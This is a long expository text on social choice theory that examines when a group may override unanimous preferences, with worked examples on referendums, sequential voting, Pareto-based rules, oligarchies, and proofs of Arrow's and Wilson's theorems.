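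This argument shows at most that the trustees may override their unanimous verdict, not that they should invest. The 25% figure depends on averaging the two estimates for each event. If the group instead takes the square root of their product, it gives each event a 30% chance and the project a 9% chance, so it declines. Nehring notes that this method would fail for a project that needs only one of the two events. Nehring also proves that for some more complicated projects, no method of combining the estimates event by event can both treat people alike and always respect a unanimous verdict.

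A simple model shows when it would be right to override the judges' unanimous verdict. Suppose that each premise had a 50% chance of being true before the vote, and that the judges assess every premise independently and with equal reliability. If two judges accept a premise and one rejects it, one acceptance cancels the rejection, so the premise is as likely to be true as if a single judge had accepted it. If the judges are right 80% of the time, all three premises hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so damages are slightly more likely to be due than not. If they are right 70% of the time, the probability is only 34%, and the unanimous verdict is the better guess. Nehring's argument doesn't use such a model, because it assumes that the judges have no private evidence left to pool. But if their votes matter only as information, the panel needs some idea of how reliable the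 judges are.

Nehring also discusses a case that counts against his position, in which only one of the two people is a trustee and the other is an onlooker whose estimates the trustee knows. Nehring thinks the lone trustee should rely on her own estimate and decline. The same information about the child's money would then lead to different decisions depending on how many people are officially in charge. He accepts that this is somewhat paradoxical, but replies that people who share responsibility form a group agent with beliefs of its own. This reply is hard to accept if the aim is to do what is best for the child, because the lone trustee and the pair should then both use averaging if it gives a better estimate, and neither should if it doesn't.

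The position is more plausible for courts, because they have to give reasons that apply to later cases. A court that accepts all three premises can't deny damages without contradicting the law it is applying. Judges may also care about the precedent each ruling on a premise sets. If they do, their agreement about damages doesn't show that they would all prefer a different ruling overall.

### A referendum on three measures

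In a referendum, the separate decisions are the outcome, so nobody can defend an unpopular result by pointing to the reasons behind it. Suppose three voters decide on three measures. A package of decisions is written as three digits, with 1 for passing a measure and 0 for rejecting it, so 110 passes the first two measures and rejects the third. Each voter opposes one measure, which she gives a weight of 3, and supports the other two, which she gives a weight of 1 each. She values a package by adding up the weights of the measures that are decided as she wants.

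| | Favourite package | Value of 111 | Value of 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 110 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 011 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 101 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |

Every measure passes by two votes to one, so the result is 111. But all three voters would prefer to reject everything. When a measure passes, its two supporters each gain 1 and its opponent loses 3. When all three pass, every voter gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, a net loss of 1. As with the sequential elimination of candidates, a majority supports each step, but every voter is on the losing side once.

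Voting separately on several offices can also overturn a unanimous preference. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief. Every winner gets two thirds of the votes, and every voter supports two of the three winners. But each voter cares most about the office where her candidate lost, so all the voters would prefer the three losers to the three winners.

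The ballots in these elections don't show which decision matters most to each voter. If the referendum voters had given all three measures equal weight, they would have cast the same votes, and 111 would have been better than 000 for all of them.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) prove in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* that a rule based on separate votes on each measure can guarantee an efficient result only if it always chooses some voter's favourite package. If the result is nobody's favourite, every voter has lost on at least one measure. The ballots don't show how much voters care about each measure, so each voter may care more about a measure they lost than about all the others combined. In that case, they would all prefer to reverse every decision.

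With two measures and an odd number of voters, majority voting guarantees an efficient result, because the two majorities share at least one voter, who gets her way on both measures. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver show that with three or more measures, or an even number of voters, no rule can guarantee efficiency while treating voters alike and deciding every measure by the same method. Benoît and Kornhauser show that using different methods for different offices, or giving voters unequal votes, doesn't solve the problem. With three or more offices, or two offices and at least three candidates for one of them, only a dictatorship guarantees an efficient result.

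These theorems concern what a voting rule can guarantee, but the failure is unlikely in a large electorate voting on only a few measures. If even one voter wants all three measures to pass, 111 is her favourite and no other package can dominate it. The risk is greater in small committees or on long ballots. With 17 measures there are 131,072 possible packages, so the winning one may well be nobody's favourite.

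The failure also requires voters to disagree about which measures matter most. If they all agree on how much each measure matters, majority voting on each issue produces the package with the highest total value to voters, so no other package can be better for everyone.

When voters decide each measure separately by majority, most of them can disagree with most of the results, which is known as *Anscombe's paradox*. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters who care equally about three measures. Two voters support all three measures, and the other three each support a different single measure. Every measure passes by three votes to two, but those last three voters, a majority, each disagree with two of the three results.

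A majority of voters can't each lose on a majority of the measures if the winning sides have at least three quarters of the votes on average. If they did, more than a quarter of all votes would be on losing sides. Baharav and colleagues prove that the same threshold works when voters give the measures different weights, as long as the average takes the weights into account.

Meeting that threshold doesn't guarantee an efficient result, though. If the three-voter referendum had a fourth measure that everyone supported with weight 15, all four measures would pass, and each voter would get her way on 17 points out of 20, or 85%. But everyone would prefer to pass only the fourth measure, because each voter would then get her way on 18 points.

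### Voting on connected propositions in sequence

A group that votes on related questions one at a time can follow the majority until its earlier decisions force an answer. For example, if a club has two places to fill and has already chosen two people, it can't admit a third.

In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) work out when majority voting on one issue at a time, with earlier decisions binding later ones, can override a unanimous view. The result depends on the sets of positions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. If every such set has at most three positions, no order of voting can override a unanimous view. Any forced answer then follows from at most two earlier majority decisions. Those majorities overlap, and anyone in both must also accept the answer, so voters can't have unanimously rejected it. If a set has four or more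 positions, some order of voting can override a unanimous view, because three majorities may have no member in common.

Suppose a club must fill two places from five candidates. All three members want candidate 5, but one also wants candidate 1, another candidate 2, and the third candidate 3. If they vote on candidates 1, 2 and 3 first, they reject each by two votes to one. They then have to admit candidates 4 and 5, although nobody wants candidate 4. No voting order prevents this in every case, because the same problem can arise with the candidates' roles exchanged.

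The same problem arises when people divide a budget among at least four claimants. If three people each want to give all the money to a different claimant, they can vote two to one to give each of those three nothing, and then have to give everything to a fourth claimant whom nobody supports.

In other cases, voting in a careful order protects unanimous views. Suppose three curators sort four paintings by artist. One thinks a, b and c are by the same artist and d is by another. The second thinks b, c and d go together and a is separate. The third groups a with b, and c with d. If they vote on a and b, then b and c, then c and d, the majority says "same artist" each time, so a and d must have the same artist. But all three curators think they don't. If the curators first compare a with every other painting, they group it only with b, and then they group c with d. Nehring and colleagues prove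 that when a group sorts items into classes or ranks them, settling every comparison involving one item before moving on to the next always respects unanimous views.

No order is safe when a verdict requires three premises to hold together. The judges in the tort case could vote on damages first and would then deny them. But that order can fail at another profile:

| | Damages | Duty | Negligence | Causation |
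|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the panel votes on these questions from left to right, it denies damages, accepts duty and accepts negligence, each by two votes to one. To be consistent, it must then conclude that the defendant didn't cause the harm, although all three judges think that he did.

### Possible remedies

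A panel can respect unanimity if it stops deciding each premise separately. Nehring discusses the *maxmin rule*, which considers every consistent set of answers and chooses one whose least popular answer has as many supporters as possible. The rule never overrides a unanimous answer, because that would mean choosing a set with an answer nobody supports over a judge's own set, in which every answer has at least one supporter.

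In the tort case, the maxmin rule denies damages but leaves a tie over which premises to reject. It can also make the answer on one premise depend on votes about another. Suppose damages require only duty and negligence, and seven judges vote four to three that there was no duty and four to three that there was negligence. Two judges who reject negligence then change their minds about duty, so five of the seven now accept it. Five judges still oppose damages, so the rule must reject one of the two premises. It now rejects negligence, which has fewer supporters than duty, although nobody has changed their mind about negligence. Nehring says this looks like a reason invented after the decision.

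For a referendum, the most direct remedy is to let people vote on whole packages. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, explain why this is difficult in practice. If voters rank every package, the group can apply an ordinary efficient rule, but the number of packages soon becomes unmanageable. A menu of four courses with six choices each, for example, has 1,296 possible packages. If voters name only their favourite package, each package may get just one vote. If an organiser makes a shortlist, the result depends heavily on which packages are left out.

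An efficient package isn't always a good compromise either. In the three-voter referendum, if each voter chose their favourite package, the result would be a three-way tie. If 110 won the draw to break the tie, it would be worth 5 to voter 1 and only 1 to each of the others, whereas 000 is worth 3 to everyone.

Baharav and colleagues consider a less demanding test, which a package passes if it does not lose a majority vote against its exact opposite. If all voters give the issues the same weights, some package passes this test and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on issues carrying more than half of the total weight. If their weights differ, the group may have to depart much further from the majority's decisions. In the three-voter referendum, 111 loses to 000, and 110 loses to 001. The packages closest to 111 that pass the test contain only one measure.

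A group can also announce each result before the next vote. Lang and Xia give an example with five residents who are considering a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two most want only the pool, two most want only the court, and all four think building both is the worst outcome. The fifth wants both. If they vote on the two projects at the same time and each votes for the projects in their favourite package, both pass by three votes to two. If they hear that the pool has passed before they vote on the court, they reject the court by four votes to one.

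Voting on the issues one at a time, in sequence, helps only when people's views on one issue depend on what happens with another. In the three-voter referendum, each voter's view of a measure stays the same whatever happens to the other measures, so the result is still 111. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* that the result can be very bad even when voters correctly predict the later votes. With ten issues and at least 201 such voters, the winning package can be worse for everyone than 969 of the other 1,023. Changing the order of the issues doesn't always prevent very bad results.

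Voters could also show how much they care about each issue. Baharav and colleagues mention *storable votes*, which people can save for decisions they care about more, and *quadratic voting*, in which people buy votes with a limited supply of credits. In a simpler scheme, each referendum voter divides ten votes among the three measures. If they all do so in proportion to their weights, each casts six votes against the measure she opposes and two for each of the others. Every measure then fails by six votes to four, so the outcome is 000.

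However, such schemes can reward misreporting. Voter 1 could cast five votes for the first measure, none on the second and five against the third. The first measure would then pass by seven votes to six, and the other two would still fail, the third by five to four. The result would be 100, which is worth 4 to voter 1 instead of 3, but nothing to voter 2.

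## How much can be decided from unanimous agreement alone?

A group that never wants to override a unanimous preference could rank x above y whenever every evaluator prefers x to y, and leave all other pairs unranked. This *unanimity relation* is transitive, because if everyone prefers x to y and y to z, everyone also prefers x to z. But it is usually incomplete. In the library example, the three evaluators agree only that the market is better than the park, so the relation ranks only one of the three pairs of sites.

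If n evaluators submit random rankings without ties, the chance that they all order a given pair the same way is 2^(1−n), because each evaluator after the first agrees with the first with probability 1/2. The chance is 1/4 for three evaluators and 1/512 for ten. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the chance that ten evaluators all agree on at least one of them is below 9%. Real evaluators agree more often than this, but a single dissenter still leaves a pair undecided.

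Any ranking rule that satisfies pairwise unanimity keeps every unanimous preference and adds other comparisons. The condition never settles a disputed pair. If one evaluator prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, the group ranking can match either evaluator's, since each evaluator's own ranking respects every unanimous preference. The condition only rules out some combinations of comparisons. For example, if everyone prefers y to z, the group can't rank z above x and x above y, because that would put z above y.

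A default order can fill the gaps that unanimity leaves. *Ordering by Unanimity* (Canidio, 2026) proposes this for blockchains, which are shared ledgers on which many applications run. The order in which a ledger executes transactions affects the results, and applications may prefer some orders to others. The procedure follows the applications' preferences where they all agree and otherwise uses the order in which the ledger lists the transactions.

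A default order can conflict with the unanimous preferences. Suppose the default is y, z, x, and two evaluators submit x, y, z and z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group can't keep both of the default's other comparisons, y above z and z above x. If the second evaluator switches to z, y, x, the two agree on nothing and the whole default stands. The rule therefore violates independence, because the collective ranking of x and z, or of y and z, has changed although neither evaluator reordered that pair. By Arrow's theorem, so does any other rule that always extends the unanimous preferences to a full ranking, unless it is a dictatorship.

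Each of Canidio's applications compares only the transactions that involve it, so the applications' "unanimous" preferences can form a cycle, as in the reward-model data where only one person judged each pair. The procedure breaks a cycle by moving one or more of the transactions in it behind the others. An attacker can exploit this by adding transactions that create a cycle.

### Treating every disagreement as a tie

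In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen described the *Pareto-extension rule*, which ranks x above y if at least one evaluator prefers x and nobody prefers y, and treats all other pairs as tied. Suppose two evaluators submit the rankings x, y, z and y, z, x, with the best option first. They disagree about x and y, and about x and z, so x ties with both. But they both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z. The ties are therefore not transitive, because if they were, y and z would be tied too.

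The rule's strict preferences are still transitive, a property called *quasi-transitivity*. But a tie doesn't mean that two options are equally good in the usual sense. If x and z were equally good, anything better than z would also be better than x, but y is better than z for everyone and only ties with x. A group that switched freely between tied options could move from y to x and then from x to z, ending up with an option that both evaluators like less than y.

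The *Pareto rule* ranks x at least as high as y only if every evaluator does. It avoids intransitive ties by leaving disputed pairs unranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, notes that this doesn't change which options can win. If no evaluator submits ties, the same options are unbeaten whether disputed pairs are unranked or tied. A group that switches freely between unranked options can also end up with an option that every evaluator ranks below the one it started with, just as it can by switching between tied options.

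### Gibbard's oligarchies

Under both rules, any evaluator can stop the group from ranking one option above another. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that something like this is unavoidable. His paper *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014), written in 1969–70, responded to Frederic Schick's proposal to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing intransitive ties.

Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule accepts every profile, satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence, and ranks or ties every pair, with transitive collective strict preferences. Gibbard proved that the rule must then have an *oligarchy*, a group of evaluators with two powers. If all its members prefer x to y, the collective result puts x above y, whatever anyone else thinks. If even one member prefers x to y, the result never puts y above x. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto"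 oligarchy, after the right of any single deputy to block decisions in the old Polish parliament.

Weymark gives a short proof. The group of all evaluators prevails whenever it agrees, so there is a smallest group, G, that always does. Suppose some members of G prefer x to y, but the result still puts y above x. By independence, we can move a third option w within the evaluators' rankings without affecting this. We put w between x and y for those members, below both for the rest of G, and above both for everyone outside G. All of G now prefers x to w, so the result puts x above w. Since y is above x, it is also above w. But the rest of G prefers y to w, while all the other evaluators prefer w to y. Under the theorem's assumptions, a group that can win one such contest against everyone else can win them all. The rest of G would then be a smaller group that always prevails, which contradicts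 the choice of G.

Gibbard considered this as embarrassing as Arrow's result. He called such an oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). A small oligarchy can ignore everyone else, and the members of a large one will rarely agree, so the slightest controversy paralyses the group. With random rankings, an oligarchy of two orders half of all pairs, an oligarchy of three a quarter, and an oligarchy of ten one in 512. An oligarchy of one, which is a dictatorship, orders every pair on which its member isn't indifferent.

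The veto seems worst when almost everyone agrees. Duddy and Piggins therefore consider a rule that expresses the collective preference for x over y as a degree between 0 and 1, equal to the share of people who prefer x. One dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0. Whether such weaker vetoes are compatible with the other conditions depends on how strictly one defines transitivity for degrees. The group must also still decide how to act on a degree such as 2/3.

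### Which conditions lead to the Pareto rule?

If a rule treats all evaluators alike, its oligarchy must contain all of them. Sen and Weymark used this to show that the rules above are the only ones of their kind. Both theorems assume at least three options and a rule that accepts every profile, treats evaluators alike, and satisfies independence, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference.

| The collective result | Pairs on which evaluators disagree | The only possible rule |
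|---|---|---|
| Must rank or tie every pair, with transitive strict preferences | Tied | Pareto-extension rule |
| Must be fully transitive, but may leave pairs unranked | Unranked | Pareto rule |

More rules become available if the group accepts a weaker standard than transitivity. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) requires only *consistency*, which forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference. A relation is consistent exactly when some full ranking agrees with all its comparisons. The paper also strengthens independence to require that the rule treat all pairs of options alike. If there are at least as many options as voters, the Pareto rule is still the only possibility. If voters outnumber the options, a rule can also rank some pairs on which voters disagree.

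With m options, the supporters of x over y must outnumber the opponents by more than m − 1 to 1, which is more than two thirds of the voters who have a preference when there are three options and more than nine tenths when there are ten. If no voter is indifferent between options, the reason is the same as for the judges' premises. When fewer than 1/m of the voters oppose each step in a chain of at most m steps, at least one voter agrees with every step, so the steps can't form a cycle.

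Suppose four voters rank three candidates. Two rank them x, y, z, one ranks them z, x, y, and one ranks them y, z, x. A rule of this kind can put x above y and y above z, each by three votes to one, but it leaves x and z unranked because the voters split evenly on that pair. The result fits the ranking x, y, z, but it isn't transitive because it doesn't put x above z.

For elections with many voters and few candidates, this is a big improvement on the Pareto rule, because one dissenter can no longer block a comparison. But Bossert and Suzumura's conditions allow some strange rules. With seven voters and three candidates, a rule may rank x above y when the vote is five to two, yet leave them unranked when it is six to one. A group would presumably want to add a condition that extra support never hurts a candidate.

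### Selecting every undominated option

A choice rule can also rely on unanimity alone, by selecting every option that isn't dominated. Kelly identified conditions that only this rule satisfies, assuming rankings without ties. For two options, the conditions are that the rule is efficient and that the winners include every option somebody ranks first. For three, Kelly adds *balancedness*, which means that if one evaluator ranks x just above w, another ranks w just above x, and both swap the two, the winners stay the same.

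The proof for three options starts by supposing that w is undominated but doesn't win. Then nobody ranks w first, and somebody must rank it second, say below x. Since x doesn't dominate w, another evaluator prefers w to x. She doesn't rank w first, so she must rank it second and x last. If both evaluators swap w and x, balancedness implies that w still doesn't win. But the first evaluator now ranks w first, so w has to win, which is a contradiction.

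With four or more options, these conditions are no longer enough. Kelly also requires that small changes have small effects. If one evaluator moves a winning option x down one place, below y, then x may stop winning or y may start winning, but not both, and nothing else may change. For exactly four options, one can instead require that moving a winner up keeps it among the winners and adds no new ones.

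The rule often selects too many options, so Kelly doesn't recommend it and accepts that some of the conditions must be undesirable. The condition on first places is an obvious one to question. It requires a candidate to be among the winners if one voter in 1,000 ranks her first, even if the other 999 rank her last.

### Requiring everyone's consent

Under unanimity as a voting procedure, a group never has to leave a choice open, because it keeps the status quo unless everyone agrees to a change. The procedure treats the options unequally. But Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, find that it gives transitive results for the widest class of preferences among rules that treat voters alike and satisfy independence and the Pareto condition. If equal treatment of options is required instead of independence, majority rule gives transitive results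 for the widest class.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell defended unanimity in 1896 as a way to decide on taxes. He reasoned that if everyone must consent to a public project and its funding, everyone will get benefits worth what they pay (*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, 2009). He imagined a parliament elected by proportional representation, so that agreement among its members would approximate agreement among citizens. According to Wagner's *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)* (2008), he later settled for majorities of three quarters or seven eighths because unanimous agreements would be too hard to reach.

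James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this defence in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that a majority can impose costs on the minority much as a factory imposes smoke on its neighbours. Only a unanimity rule guarantees that nobody bears such costs. The rule needn't prevent useful changes, because the winners can compensate the losers.

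Suppose the smoke costs the neighbours £50,000 and a filter would cost the factory £30,000. If the neighbours pay the factory £40,000 to install the filter, each side gains £10,000, so both can agree. If the smoke cost them only £20,000, no payment would satisfy both sides, and Buchanan and Tullock would say that there was no real problem to solve. But this assumes that the factory is free to pollute at the start. If the neighbours were entitled to clean air, the factory would have to pay for the filter. Unanimous agreement can lead to a filter whichever side starts with the entitlement, but the status quo determines who pays.

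Buchanan and Tullock accept that bargaining until everyone agrees can take more time and effort than the agreement is worth. People who are choosing a constitution don't know which side they will be on in later disputes, so they may all agree to settle some matters by less than a unanimous vote. Buchanan and Tullock therefore treat majority rule as an expedient, justified only by the difficulty of reaching unanimous agreement.

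When there are only two options, a group can avoid deadlock without favouring the status quo. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, suggest consulting smaller groups in a fixed order until one is unanimous. The last group has a single member, so the process always ends. Majority rule among three people works this way. If the first two agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the third decides. For example, seven professors might choose between two job candidates. The two full professors decide if they agree, then the two associate professors, then two of the assistant professors, and finally the remaining assistant professor. If their preferences were random, fewer than four professors would have to assess the candidates on average. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou prove that, without ties, every strategy-proof rule that treats the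 two options alike is equivalent to a procedure of this kind.

### Does requiring consent lead to efficient outcomes?

*The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules* (Dougherty and Edward, 2004) identifies the standard behind Buchanan and Tullock's defence of unanimity, which is that the status quo should stand unless a change meets the Pareto criterion. A group may instead care about ending up with an efficient outcome, even if some people lose along the way. *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto* (Dougherty and Edward, 2005) compares unanimity and majority rule in a model where the options lie along a line and people don't choose their proposals strategically. Majority rule is almost always better at selecting efficient outcomes when proposals are random, and it does at least as well as unanimity when people propose their own ideal points.

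Suppose a street runs from 0 to 10, and three residents want a bus stop as close as possible to their homes at 2, 5 and 8. Every location from 2 to 8 is efficient, because any move from there takes the stop further from someone. The stop is now at 0, and somebody proposes a random location. The resident at 2 accepts only locations below 4, so unanimity moves the stop to an efficient location only if the proposal falls between 2 and 4. The chance of that is 20%. Under majority rule the chance is 60%, because the other two residents accept any location and their two votes are enough.

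With unlimited proposals, however, unanimity eventually moves the stop to an efficient location that everyone prefers to 0. Majority rule's advantage in this example is speed, but it moves the stop ever closer to 5, another efficient location, where the resident at 2 is worse off than with the stop at 0.

In *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) tested both rules in the laboratory, with options that varied in two dimensions. Groups using majority rule reached efficient outcomes sooner than groups using unanimity rule, were more likely to have one at the end, and moved away from efficient outcomes no more often. These results are evidence against the claim that unanimity rule achieves efficiency more reliably, but not against using it to protect people from losses.

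Counting efficient outcomes also ignores how much a group loses by choosing an inefficient one. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "Pareto optimality is not like virginity or justice". Schelling meant that an inefficient outcome is one the group could improve, and how much the inefficiency matters depends on how large the improvement would be. Bus stops at 1.9 and at 0 are both inefficient, but moving the stop to 2 would bring it only 0.1 closer to each resident in the first case and 2 closer in the second.

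## What does unanimity contribute to Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's theorem applies to ranking rules for three or more options and a finite number of evaluators. If such a rule accepts every profile and satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it has a *dictator*, an evaluator whose strict preferences always become the collective ones. Unanimity looks like the safest of these conditions, and a group gains almost nothing by giving it up, because very few rules satisfy independence even without it. The usual proof nevertheless relies on unanimity throughout.

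A dictator in this sense can leave some decisions to others. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* describes a company whose chief executive ranks four options, w, x, y and z. If she is indifferent between x and y, another executive chooses between them, and if she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. But she can't have three different people break her ties between x and y, y and z, and x and z, because their choices could form a cycle.

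A dictator in Arrow's sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority, where one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He is on the winning side of every vote, so he counts as a dictator. This can happen only because some profiles never arise. If the rule accepts every profile, a dictator prevails even when everyone else has the opposite preference.

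### The proof

A group of evaluators is *decisive* over x against y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, whatever the other evaluators prefer. A dictator is an evaluator who is decisive over every pair. The proof starts with a large decisive group and shrinks it until one evaluator is left.

Pairwise unanimity supplies the large group, because it means exactly that the group of all evaluators is decisive over every pair.

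The proof also needs unanimity to spread a group's power from one pair of options to the rest. Suppose that x comes out above y when all the members of a group G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let z be any third option. Consider a profile at which the members of G rank the three options x, y, z, and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Then:

1. The collective ranking puts x above y, because G gets its way on this pair.
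2. It puts y above z, because everyone prefers y to z. This step uses pairwise unanimity.
3. It therefore puts x above z, because it is transitive.

All members of G prefer x to z, but the others may rank x and z in any way. By independence, nothing else about the profile affects the collective comparison of x and z. So G is decisive over x against z.

A similar profile lets us replace the better option instead of the worse one. If G ranks the options z, x, y and everyone else ranks x below both z and y, then unanimity puts z above x and G's power puts x above y, so z ranks above y. Alternating these two moves extends G's power to every pair. For example, power over x against y leads to power over x against z, then over y against z, and then over y against x.

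Now suppose that G is decisive over every pair and has at least two members. Divide it into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂, and arrange the rankings as in Condorcet's paradox:

| | G₁ | G₂ | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Third | z | x | y |

All of G prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. If it also puts x above z, it agrees with G₁ on that pair even though everyone else prefers z to x. Otherwise z is at least as high as x, so y is above x, and the ranking agrees with G₂ on that pair even though everyone else prefers x to y. In either case, the argument above, which relies on unanimity, shows that the group whose preference was followed is decisive on every pair. As Endriss explains, we can repeat the division until the decisive group has only one member.

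Majority voting among three evaluators avoids this conclusion only because it fails to produce a ranking. Any two of the evaluators are decisive over every pair, so the result at this profile is Condorcet's cycle.

### Why a compromise fails

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) gives a newer proof that shows more directly how independence and unanimity conflict. Suppose that one evaluator ranks three options b, a, c and another ranks them a, c, b. The ranking a, b, c looks like a reasonable compromise. It respects the only preference the two share, for a over c, and the Borda count also produces it.

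Now suppose the first evaluator switches to b, c, a and the second to c, a, b. Neither has changed how she compares a with b, or b with c. By independence, the collective ranking must still put a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c. But both evaluators now prefer c to a. The Borda count satisfies unanimity by changing its result to c, b, a, which violates independence.

For rankings without ties, the same thing happens whenever the collective ranking is one that nobody submitted. Every evaluator then disagrees with it about at least one pair of neighbouring options. For each evaluator, we can cut the collective ranking at every such pair and reverse the order of the pieces. The resulting ranking keeps her view of every pair of neighbours in the collective ranking, but puts that ranking's last option above its first. If all the evaluators switch to their new rankings, independence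 keeps the collective ranking as it was, and it now violates a unanimous preference.

So under these two conditions, the collective ranking must always match some individual's ranking. Bonifacio then shows that it must match the same person's ranking at every profile.

### Does dropping unanimity help?

Without unanimity, the theorem's other conditions allow a rule that returns the same ranking whatever the evaluators prefer. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson excluded this with a much weaker condition, *weak non-imposition*. It requires that for any two options x and y, the rule ranks x at least as high as y at some profile, so no strict preference is fixed in advance.

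Wilson proved that the rule must then either tie all the options at every profile, have a dictator, or have an *inverse dictator*, whose strict preferences it always reverses. Mossel (2009) shows in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* that if neither the evaluators nor the rule may use ties, exactly 2n rules remain for n evaluators. For each evaluator, one rule copies that evaluator's ranking and another reverses it.

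Yasusuke Murakami had already shown in 1968 that the rule must have a dictator or an inverse dictator. He used *strict non-imposition*, which requires that, for any two alternatives x and y, x comes out strictly above y at some profile. Holliday and Kelley point out in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice* that Wilson's condition, weak non-imposition, implies Murakami's unless the rule always ties everything, although later authors thought Wilson's theorem was stronger. To see why, suppose that a comes out above b at some profile. By weak non-imposition, some profile puts x at least as high as a, and another puts b at least as high as y. By independence, we can combine these three comparisons in one profile, where x comes out above y. If x is b or y is a, the argument takes a few more steps.

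Unanimity matters so little because a rule satisfying independence and weak non-imposition either always ties everything, respects every unanimous preference, or reverses every unanimous preference. Malawski and Zhou (1994) show this in *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle*.

To see why, set aside the rule that always ties everything, so that strict non-imposition holds. Suppose that x comes out above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Take a profile at which y comes out above z, and move x to the top of everyone's ranking. Everyone now prefers x to y, so x comes out above y. Nobody has changed their comparison of y and z, so y still comes out above z, and therefore x also comes out above z. By independence, x comes out above z whenever everyone prefers x to z. Respect for unanimity on one pair therefore extends to other pairs, and a similar argument that moves an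 option to the bottom allows it to be extended to every pair.

Reversals of unanimous preferences spread in the same way. The remaining possibility is that the rule ties any two options whenever everyone prefers one to the other. But then moving x to the top of everyone's ranking would tie it with both y and z, so the rule couldn't rank y above z.

If a rule reverses every unanimous preference, reversing all its results gives a new rule that satisfies both unanimity and independence. By Arrow's theorem, the new rule has a dictator, who must be an inverse dictator under the original rule. Malawski and Zhou therefore describe the Pareto principle as "virtually redundant" in Arrow's theorem, and Wilson's theorem as a corollary of Arrow's. Tanaka's *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* (2003) proves the result for inverse dictators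 directly, by shrinking groups whose shared preferences the rule always reverses.

In Arrow's 1950 derivation of unanimity, the assumption that moving an option up in people's rankings never counts against it served only to exclude rules that reverse what everybody wants.

The redundancy depends on which profiles are admissible. *On the Arrow and Wilson impossibility theorems* (Campbell and Kelly, 2003) gives restricted sets of preferences for which one of the two theorems holds and the other fails. According to Holliday and Kelley, letting the rule leave pairs unranked adds only one more possibility to the list, which is that the rule may leave two options unranked whenever everyone prefers the same one.

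### Dividing the options among people

A group could also give up weak non-imposition and fix some comparisons in advance. Wilson found that, under independence, the options then fall into blocks, and the rule always ranks everything in a higher block above everything in a lower one. Within a block of three or more options, the rule either always ties all the options or has a dictator or an inverse dictator. Only a block of two can use some other method, such as a majority vote.

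Suppose a town council ranks six projects: three for schools, two for roads and one for a park. It always puts schools first, then roads, then the park. One member decides the order of the school projects, and another decides the order of the road projects. This rule divides power between two members and satisfies independence. But even if every member prefers a particular road project to a particular school project, the school project still ranks higher.

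The example also shows why the proof of Arrow's theorem needs unanimity to extend a person's power from one pair of alternatives to others. The member in charge of roads can rank one road project, x, above the other, y. If everyone prefers y to a school project, z, unanimity would require y to rank above z. Then x would also rank above z, which would give her power over that pair too. Without unanimity, she controls only how the road projects rank against each other.

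Cato and Sekiguchi (2010), in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, measure what such a division costs. Six options form 30 ordered pairs, if we count x against y and y against x separately. With blocks of three, two and one, the people in charge control 6 pairs, 2 pairs and none, so the rule fixes the other 22. Dividing the options into three blocks of two gives three people control of 2 pairs each. Power is now more equal, but the rule fixes 24 pairs. The same calculation for other divisions, with one person in charge of each block, gives:

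| Sizes of the blocks | Ordered pairs that somebody controls | Ordered pairs fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 5, 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3, 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 22 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 30 |

Dividing a block always adds fixed pairs, because nobody controls the comparisons between the two parts. Cato and Sekiguchi prove more generally that making the block sizes more equal never reduces the number of fixed pairs.

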